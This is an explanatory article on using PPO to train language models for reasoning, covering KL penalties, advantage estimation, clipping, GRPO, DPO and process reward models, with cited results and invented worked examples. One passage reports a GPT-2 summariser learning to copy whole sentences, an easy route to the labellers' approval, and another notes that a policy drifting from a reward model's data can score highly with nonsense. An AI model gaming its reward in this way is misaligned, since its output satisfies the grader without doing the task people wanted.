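# Proximal Policy Optimization for language-model reasoning: step-by-step rewards, advantage normalisation and batch size

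## How PPO trains a language model

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning that it trains a system through trial and reward. In each round of training, a language model writes responses to a batch of prompts and a grader scores them. PPO then makes the choices that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. It is called "proximal" because it deliberately keeps each change to the model small. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) for use on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the usual way to fit chatbots to human preferences. Developers now also use PPO and its variants to train models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

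Using PPO to train models to reason raises two practical questions: whether a model learns more from a reward for each step of a solution than from one at the end, and which settings keep a training run from going wrong. The answers to both depend on the details of a single round of training.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe this in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state, $s_t$, is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, $y_t$, from a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000 entries. The policy, $\pi$, is the model itself, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A rollout is one response sampled during training, together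 with its reward.

Text generation is an unusual reinforcement learning problem. Writing a token always leads to a predictable next state, the existing text plus that token, whereas a robot that moves its leg may end up in any of several positions. The reward is also unusual because it usually arrives only once, after the last token. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the whole response then amounts to a single action, which makes the task a bandit problem. Most implementations therefore don't discount later rewards. They set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, so that a reward at the end counts in full for the first token. PPO still works token by token, and much of its machinery exists to spread the single score over hundreds of tokens.

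### Where the reward comes from

PPO starts from a model that can already write. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known recipe for training it further in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used the recipe to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. It is generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and has three stages.

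In the first, hired labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts. These rankings trained a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the reward model's loss is

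$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. PPO is the third stage. It ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, because the reward model now stood in for the labellers.

The reward model was an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and when the team trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on others, the models predicted the preferred response in 69.6% of cases. For mathematics and code, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier is a program that compares the final answer with a known one, or runs unit tests, and returns a reward such as 1 or 0. Using a verifier changes only the source of $R$, not the rest of the algorithm.

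A round of InstructGPT's training began with a batch of 512 rollouts, each scored in this way. Before the policy learns from the scores, PPO for language models subtracts a charge for drifting. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, reads the same response, and the program compares the two models' probabilities at every token. The reward for token $t$ becomes

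$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \quad \text{plus } R \text{ if } t \text{ is the last token } T$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalised. If the policy gave a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25, the penalty at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 is $0.02 \times \log 2$, or about 0.014. If the policy has made a token less likely, the penalty is negative and slightly raises the reward. Averaged over many responses, the log-ratios add up to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the KL penalty.

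Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and a policy that produces very different text can get high scores for nonsense. The penalty also keeps the policy's output varied. They sometimes adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end with quite different divergences. Most recent implementations keep $\beta$ constant, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), whose runs mostly used 0.05.

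### From rewards to advantages

How much the policy should learn from a reward depends on how much reward was expected. A correct answer is more informative on a problem the policy usually fails than on one it usually solves. PPO therefore trains a second network, called the value model or critic, to estimate the expected reward. Given an unfinished response, it predicts the total reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. If the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and there is no KL penalty, the ideal prediction is the probability that the policy will reach the correct answer from that point.

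The quantity that drives learning is the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it as the expected reward after taking an action minus the expected reward before choosing one. A positive advantage means that the token was better than the policy's average choice at that point. Nobody can observe this number directly, so PPO estimates it from the rewards and the value model's predictions. The building block is the temporal-difference residual:

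$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The residual is the reward for the token, plus the prediction after it, minus the prediction before it. In the middle of a response, $r_t$ contains only a tiny KL penalty, so the residual is roughly how much the token changes the prediction. If the policy drops a minus sign and the predicted chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the residual is about −0.3.

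A single residual is only as good as the value model. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) hedges by adding in the later residuals with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only the token's own residual counts, and the estimate leans entirely on the value model. At $\lambda = 1$ with no discounting, all the residuals count equally, and something convenient happens:

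$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \big[r_k + V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)\big] = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k - V(s_t)$$

Every prediction between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The prediction after the final token is zero, since no reward remains to collect. Leaving the KL charges aside, the only reward left in the sum is the final one, and the formula reduces to

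$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

The advantage of a token is the final reward minus what the value model predicted just before the policy wrote it.

An invented example shows what $\lambda$ does. A three-token response ends in a correct answer and earns a reward of 1. The value model predicted 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.4 before the third.

| Token | Prediction before it | Residual | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
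|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The value model's estimate of success fell after the second token. With $\lambda = 0$, PPO therefore makes that token less likely, whereas with $\lambda = 1$ it uses the final reward and makes all three tokens more likely. When a response fails and receives a reward of 0, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ pushes down the probability of every token, including those in correct steps, and pushes hardest where the value model's estimate was highest.

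In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda = 1$ introduces no bias, or systematic error, however bad the value model is. But the estimates are noisy, because each one depends on all the random events that come afterwards. Lower values reduce the noise but introduce bias from the value model's errors. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias the worse problem, since more data averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias. Long chains of reasoning are particularly hard for the value model, and a good deal of later work tries to improve it.

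Many implementations rescale the advantages at this point, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This is advantage normalisation.

### The two updates

PPO now has an advantage for every token in the batch. The simplest policy update would raise the probability of each token in proportion to its advantage. Rollouts are expensive, though, and it is tempting to take several updates from the same batch. In the PPO paper Schulman and colleagues warn that doing this with the simple objective often changes the policy destructively. Their remedy starts from the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it:

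$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters in training. PPO then maximises the average, over all tokens, of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest endpoint. InstructGPT used $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which also did best in the original PPO experiments.

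If a token had probability 0.30 when the policy wrote it and has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until the probability reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. Above that, the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops improving the objective at 0.24. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the gradient when the probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if other updates have lowered the positive-advantage token's probability to 0.20, the unclipped term is smaller, so its gradient pushes the probability back up. Lambert works through all six combinations of advantage sign and ratio and finds that the gradient vanishes in only two, where the policy has already moved in the desired direction by more than $\varepsilon$. Clipping removes only the token's own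 gradient, so updates from other tokens can still move its probability past the limit.

At the first update of a round, the ratio is exactly 1 everywhere, so the clip has no effect until the second update. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into eight minibatches of 64 and went through the batch once, making one update per minibatch. Ziegler and colleagues had gone through each batch four times, using the whole batch as one minibatch.

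The original evidence for clipping is strong, but it comes from small networks trained on seven simulated robot tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The unclipped objective averaged −0.39, worse than not training at all. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version that used a KL penalty between successive policies instead. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each and started from random behaviour. A language model has billions of parameters and starts out competent, so the ranking of these methods may not hold for it.

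The value model gets its own update, which minimises a squared error:

$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s_t) - \hat{V}_t\big)^2$$

The target $\hat{V}_t$ estimates the total reward from token $t$ onwards. It can be the sum of the observed rewards, or the GAE advantage plus the old value prediction. The two are equal when $\lambda = 1$ and rewards are not discounted. Implementations can combine the policy and value updates by adding a weighted value loss to the policy loss. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives this combined loss.

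The program then discards the rollouts, and the updated policy generates a new batch. InstructGPT's training took 500 rounds, with 256,000 rollouts and 4,000 updates in total, and used each prompt about eight times.

### Four models in memory, and two ways to need fewer

PPO with a learned reward keeps four models in memory. The policy and the value model change during training, while the reference model and the reward model normally stay frozen. The old policy in the ratio doesn't require a fifth model, because the program can store the probabilities of the sampled tokens when the policy generates them. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the resources needed by using a reward model and a value model of 6 billion parameters each, even with their 175-billion-parameter policy. Training a reward model at the full size was also less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model.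 If a verifier replaces the reward model, the value model is the obvious next one to remove.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) cuts it. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they gave two reasons: the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make it accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of response $i$ is

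$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

and every token in the response receives this same number. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. If a verifier accepts 16 of 64 answers, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. If all 64 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the advantages. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective. It moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. DeepSeek used it again for a much larger general-purpose model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

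Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) goes further and drops reinforcement learning altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the goal that RLHF pursues, high reward minus a KL penalty. The best possible policy for that goal has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescales. Read backwards, this means that any policy implies a reward, equal to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting the implied reward into the reward model's pairwise loss makes the extra term cancel and leaves

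$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big)$$

where $d(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response $y$ and the reference model's. Training on this loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest corrections for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. It needs only the policy and the reference model, and the policy writes nothing while it trains. The pairs come from a fixed collection, usually written by an earlier model, so DPO in this basic form never grades what the policy would write now.

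### From robots to mathematics

The 2017 PPO paper did not deal with language. That same year, a separate group, Christiano and colleagues, showed that a system could learn Atari games from people's choices between pairs of short clips. Ziegler and colleagues combined the two methods on text in 2019, using PPO to fine-tune a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After training on only 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote story continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation worked less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate and labellers could check for it quickly.

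InstructGPT followed in 2022. Labellers preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. RLHF with PPO became the standard approach.

Rewards then began to depend more directly on whether answers were correct. *DeepSeekMath* still used a learned reward model, but its training labels came from checking answers. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 51.7% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Lambert traces the next steps through two open recipes. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI added a short final stage of training against verifiers, on roughly 10,000 prompts. For R1, DeepSeek made the verifier stage central and ran it until performance on a range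 of benchmarks stopped improving, then finished with a round that mixed verifier and preference rewards. By 2026 several developers were using extensive reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, which they then merged into one.

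## Why PPO is thought to suit reasoning in checkable steps

PPO gives every token its own advantage, and it needs a value model to do so. GRPO and DPO manage without one. The usual case for paying the extra cost appears in Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* GRPO learns only from the result of a whole response, they write, while PPO can use feedback on single tokens, so PPO may have more potential on hard problems. They wrote this in a paper about plain PPO failing on long mathematical solutions, so the potential was still something to unlock. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

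1. An error in reasoning often sits in one step.
2. PPO accepts a reward at any token and gives each token its own advantage.
3. PPO trains on the model's own current attempts, so feedback falls on the mistakes it makes now.
4. More precise credit makes the model learn faster or better.

"Credit" is the technical term here. Working out which actions caused a result is the credit assignment problem.

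### How often one step is to blame

A single wrong step can invalidate everything that follows it, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of how well models find mistakes in mathematical solutions, therefore requires them to identify only the earliest error. Later steps may follow logically from a false result, so whether they count as correct is debatable.

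When a solution fails, its first mistake often comes late. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find these mistakes, and more than 60% came after the 50th step. They split the text into steps at line breaks, so the steps are short, but a method that penalises the whole response still discourages a lot of sound work along with the mistake.

But a wrong step doesn't always ruin a solution. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a 97-step solution in which some errors did not spread, because the model recomputed the values and corrected itself. A correct step doesn't always help, either. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each step changed the model's chance of solving a problem from the MATH benchmark, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. The premise still holds in a modified form, in which a few steps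 account for most of the change in the chance of success, and they aren't necessarily the ones a grader would mark wrong. This suits PPO, because its value model is supposed to predict that chance.

### What PPO does with a wrong step

PPO can use a reward at every token, so if a grader scores individual steps, each score can go at the last token of its step. Even with a single reward at the end, GAE produces a different advantage for each token, which *FIPO* (2026) describes as dense supervision at every step.

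In this invented example, a solution has four steps and a mistake in step 3. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. To keep the numbers short, each step counts as one action. The GRPO column is for a group in which half the responses were correct.

| Step | Predicted success before it | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −1 |
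| 3 (wrong) | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, PPO reinforces the two good steps and penalises step 3 the most. Step 4 gets a small penalty because the value model still estimated a 20% chance of recovery. With $\lambda = 1$, step 3 also gets the largest penalty, but steps 1 and 2 are penalised nearly as much. GRPO penalises all four steps equally.

Over many responses, the rewards for a good step outweigh the penalties. If the predictions are accurate, 70% of attempts that get through step 2 succeed. With $\lambda = 1$, step 2 then receives $1 - 0.6 = +0.4$ in the successful attempts and $-0.6$ in the others, an average of $0.7 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = +0.1$. With $\lambda = 0$, it receives $+0.1$ in every such attempt. GRPO works similarly, because good steps appear more often in successful responses. Uniform credit therefore pushes the model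 in roughly the right direction, but it takes many responses to do so, and the main hope for finer credit is that it will need fewer.

All this assumes that the value model detects the mistake. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which it did not. A solution moved from a correct statement to the false claim "The only solution is x=0". Across many completions started before and after that claim, the model's success rate fell by 0.992, whereas PPO's value model predicted a rise of 0.036.

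A similar miss in the invented example would put the prediction before step 4 at 0.74 instead of 0.2. With $\lambda = 0$, step 3 would receive +0.04 and step 4 −0.74, so PPO would slightly reinforce the mistake and penalise the step that followed from it. With $\lambda = 1$, the two steps would receive −0.7 and −0.74, so the mistake would no longer stand out. Wang and colleagues found that such misses were common and that the value model got the direction of change right only about half the time.

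A step reward can make up for this. If a grader adds −0.5 at the end of step 3, that step's advantage with $\lambda = 0$ becomes −0.46, even though the value model missed the mistake. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty also lowers the advantages of steps 1 and 2, since each step's advantage includes every later reward.

### Learning from current mistakes

PPO learns from responses that the policy has just generated. GRPO does too, so this distinguishes PPO only from methods that train on a fixed dataset, such as basic DPO. DPO can also be run in rounds, using preference pairs built from the model's own solutions. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) did this for one of its baselines, with four rounds of about 3,000 prompts each. It stored up to 50,000 pairs, so some older ones stayed in use.

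A model can learn from its own attempts only if some of them succeed. On the Olympiad-level problems that Yang and colleagues used, more than 80% of the groups of sampled responses contained no correct response at the start of training. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal. PPO hardly does better once its value model has learned to predict rewards near 0, because subtracting that prediction from a reward of 0 leaves almost no advantage.

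Finding the mistake may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. When the model continued from just before the first error in a failed solution, it succeeded 0.07% of the time, no better than the 0.10% it managed from the beginning. They then showed the model a reference solution and had it write a replacement for the wrong step. Continuations from the replacement succeeded 1.56% of the time. On problems this hard, penalising the wrong step teaches the policy to avoid it, but the policy almost never finds the better step by itself.

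### Whether finer credit speeds up learning

The cleanest test comes from Kazemnejad and colleagues, who kept PPO's settings and changed only how it computes advantages. Their method, VinePPO, has no value model. Instead, the policy generates nine new completions at each step of a solution, and the value at that point is the fraction that reach the correct answer. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, as in the $\lambda = 0$ column above, and every token in the step is assigned that advantage.

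VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in 9 times fewer updates with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 2.8 times fewer with a 7-billion-parameter one. Generating the extra endings made each update up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the larger one, but VinePPO still reached that accuracy 3.0 and 1.5 times faster overall. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the settings for ordinary PPO, so if anything the comparison favoured PPO. They also tried one, three and nine endings per step with the small model, and accuracy rose with the number of endings. These results are good evidence that more accurate credit assignment caused the improvement, at least for small models on school and competition mathematics.

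Finer credit also helps without PPO. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the model find the first wrong step in its own failed response, go back to just before that step, and write a group of new continuations. GRPO's formula compares their rewards, and the update applies only to the new text. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, training with this method was two to three times faster than with standard GRPO and reached a higher pass rate. It was also two to three times faster than going back to a random step, which suggests that choosing the right step mattered more than the extra sampling.

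They also prove a result for an idealised algorithm in which an oracle picks out the states where a clearly better action exists. If these make up a share $p$ of the states the policy visits, the number of samples needed falls by a factor of $1/p^2$ and the guaranteed improvement per round rises by a factor of $1/p$, apart from constants. With one such state in ten, the algorithm needs a hundredth of the samples and guarantees ten times the improvement. A real model judges its own errors much less reliably than the oracle, and the measured gain was far smaller.

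### The whole response as a single action

The opposite view is that splitting a response into tokens gains nothing. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, made the case for RLHF. They adopt the bandit view, in which the whole response is one action. This lets them use REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method whose update follows

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

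where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward so far. A variant called RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each.

The models were trained to write summaries and to hold helpful, harmless conversations, and GPT-4 judged how often their outputs beat reference answers. "Vanilla policy gradient" in the table still gives each token its own advantage, but with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping.

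| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that modelling partial responses was unnecessary. Their figures support that, but most of PPO's deficit disappears without treating the whole response as a single action. On the Llama model, vanilla policy gradient, which still works token by token, recovers 20.3 of the 23.3 points between PPO and REINFORCE. Treating the response as one action adds the last three. The experiments included no reasoning tasks and no rewards before the end of the response, and the paper lists intermediate rewards as unstudied.

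*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to mathematics, where a verifier supplies the reward. SPPO keeps a value model but has it predict success from the prompt alone. Every token then receives the same advantage, the final reward minus that prediction. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.06% with SPPO, 47.08% with GRPO and 44.06% with ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO left the model slightly worse than before training. *SPPO* attributes this to PPO's value model, which distinguished right solutions from wrong ones only near the end, so its token-level advantages were mostly noise.

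If so, a better value model should reverse the result, and six months later TPPO's did. TPPO keeps token-level advantages but predicts value by adding up small changes along the response. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 45.9% on mathematics, against 38.0% for SPPO, 38.5% for GRPO and 37.5% for PPO. SPPO therefore beat a version of PPO with a poor value model, which doesn't show that token-level credit is useless. However, TPPO's value model still predicted the direction of change only slightly better than chance, so accurate credit for individual steps may not explain the whole gain.

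### Step credit inside GRPO

Another objection is that GRPO distinguishes between steps more than it appears to. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, note that several responses in a group often begin with the same words. Suppose two of four responses share their first step, one of those two reaches the correct answer, and the other three responses fail. The average reward is 0.25, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The shared step receives both +0.75 and −0.25, an average of +0.25. This is the same as giving the step its own reward, equal to the success rate of the responses that contain it (0.5), and subtracting the group average.

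Sullivan and Koller prove that, for every group, GRPO with one reward per response has exactly the same loss as a version with such step rewards. The proof assumes one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect, and equal weight for every token in the group. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six responses, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained responses that shared a beginning. With groups of 36, every group did.

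The overlap has to be exact, though, token for token from the start of the response. Two responses that make the same mistake in different words share no credit for it. In the four-step example, the wrong step would get its own score only if another response had repeated all three steps verbatim. After a response diverges from the rest, every token still gets the final result. Because the two losses are equal, the theorem adds no information that GRPO lacked and only describes the averaging that makes uniform credit work.

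Sullivan and Koller noticed that GRPO weights a shared step by the number of responses that contain it. This can make a promising opening less likely if most of its continuations failed. Dividing the step's weight by that number improved on standard GRPO in 15 of 20 benchmark comparisons.

### Can use, needs, uses better

People who recommend PPO for step-by-step reasoning often don't distinguish between the claims that PPO can use step rewards, that it needs them, and that it uses them better than competing algorithms do.

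PPO can use step-by-step rewards. According to Sullivan and Koller, developers have usually paired step graders with PPO or similar algorithms, whereas GRPO has needed changes to accept them.

PPO doesn't need step-by-step rewards. VinePPO and TPPO both improved on PPO using only a reward for the final answer. PPO also beat DPO on programming contests in 2024 with one reward per response, so that result doesn't show whether step rewards help.

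The claim that PPO uses step rewards better has the least support. GRPO needs only small changes to use them. In the version that *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes, GRPO normalises the step scores across the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of those normalised scores from its own step onwards. DPO can also compare single steps instead of whole solutions. PPO did clearly worse than GRPO in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), which trained models of 1 to 16 million parameters to check their own steps. PPO improved the models that did no checking but worsened those that did, perhaps because checking makes success harder for a value model to predict. Results from models this small are weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

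A fair test would give PPO and a rival the same information about steps. *GPO* (2025) comes close, with a method that concentrates training on the most critical steps of a solution and works with either PPO or DPO. The method raised all seven reported scores for both, by 0.5 to 8.2 points for PPO and by 1.1 to 6.7 for DPO. With the method added, PPO scored higher than DPO on three of the seven, lower on three, and the same on one.

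## How a grader model's step scores become rewards

The grader is a process reward model (PRM), a language model that reads a problem and a solution and scores each step. A program has to split each response into steps, collect the scores and assign them to tokens. GAE then computes advantages from these scores as it would from any other rewards. What the policy learns depends on what the scores measure and how they add up over a response.

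### Cutting the response and scoring the steps

Most programs split solutions into steps at line breaks. To make those breaks fall in sensible places, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned their solution-writing model on correct solutions with one step per line, only to teach it this format. Even so, a line can hold a whole argument or just a repeated equation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list other methods, such as merging adjacent steps, choosing boundaries by the model's confidence, or scoring every token instead of every step.

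The grader produces its score after the last token of a step. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict one extra token there, standing for positive, neutral or negative, so a single pass over the solution gives every score. Lambert shows how training code handles this. Every token inside a step carries the label −100, which tells the program to ignore it, and only the last token carries a real label. With two classes, the loss for step $k$ is

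$$-\big[\,y_k \log c_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-c_k)\,\big]$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and $c_k$ is the grader's probability that the step is good. That probability is the step's score.

### From step scores to token advantages

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the placement formally. If step $k$ ends at token $\tau_k$, the reward is

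$$r_t = c_k \text{ if } t = \tau_k, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ at every other token}$$

The KL penalty and any reward for the final answer come on top. Because GAE weights later residuals by powers of $\gamma\lambda$, the score of step $k$ adds

$$(\gamma\lambda)^{\tau_k - t}\, c_k$$

to the advantage of every token $t$ up to the end of the step, and nothing to the tokens after it.

The weights shrink with each token, not each step. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 50 places before the end of the step receives only about 8% of the score directly. With $\lambda = 0$, the whole score goes to the last token, which may be a full stop. With $\lambda = 1$, every earlier token receives the full score, including tokens in earlier steps. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the value model has to supply the rest of the credit for earlier tokens. It trains on the same rewards, so its predictions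 come to include later step scores, and a token that makes a bad score more likely lowers the prediction immediately.

### Where the grader's labels come from

Human marks are the most direct source of step labels. Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to mark each step in solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. The labellers were given the correct final answer but no worked solution, which might have biased them towards one route. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

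To make each label more useful, the team mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current grader rated highly, since the grader must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a smaller simulation with a model in place of the labellers, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. Lightman and colleagues used the grader to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, ranking them by the product of their step scores, but did not train a policy on those scores. The grader's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems.

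In one labelling convention, annotators stop at the first negative step. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes another, in which annotators find the first significant error and every later step counts as incorrect too. The choice hardly matters when the grader is used to pick solutions, because one bad step is enough to rule a solution out. It matters more in PPO, where the policy keeps writing after a mistake and the grader scores those later steps too. A grader trained only on labels up to the first error has had no training on steps that follow one.

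*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human marks with sampling. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution eight times from the end of a given step, and a program checks the answers. The "hard" rule labels the step good if any of the eight answers is right, while the "soft" rule uses the share that are right. This produced step labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

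They also marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the labels. Hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. Agreement fell because extra attempts make at least one success more likely, even from a bad step. If the completer succeeds in 10% of its attempts from a step that looks hopeless, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four attempts and 57% with eight. Soft labels moved closer to the human marks as the number of continuations grew, but graders trained on hard and soft labels were about equally good at picking solutions.

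On MATH, this grader picked solutions better than one trained on PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to having four times as much data, and to GPT-4 having written the PRM800K solutions, whereas the solutions being judged came from weaker open models. However, a step's label also depends on the completer, the model that finishes the solution from that step. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that had not trained on the questions gave markedly worse ones.

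Sampling is also expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that it takes about ten times more rollouts for each step, too many to relabel the policy's output in every round. Their method, PRIME, needs no step labels. It starts with two copies of one language model and freezes one of them as the reference. It trains the other, $\pi_\phi$, so that the quantity

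$$v(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

predicts whether the verifier will accept response $y$ to prompt $x$. This has the same form as the reward that DPO reads off a policy. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so $v(y)$ splits into one reward per token:

$$c_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

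With PRIME's $\beta$ of 0.05, a token gets a reward of about 0.02 if the trained copy gives it probability 0.3 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2. All token rewards begin at zero because the two copies start identical. Nobody has to decide where a step ends. The program can update the grader in every round because the verifier has already judged every rollout. A round took 680 seconds with the grader and 531 without it.

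PRIME normally uses neither GAE nor a value model. It subtracts a baseline, computed from the other responses to the same prompt, from each implicit reward, then sums the results from each token onwards. It handles the verifier's reward separately in the same way, adds the two results, and updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

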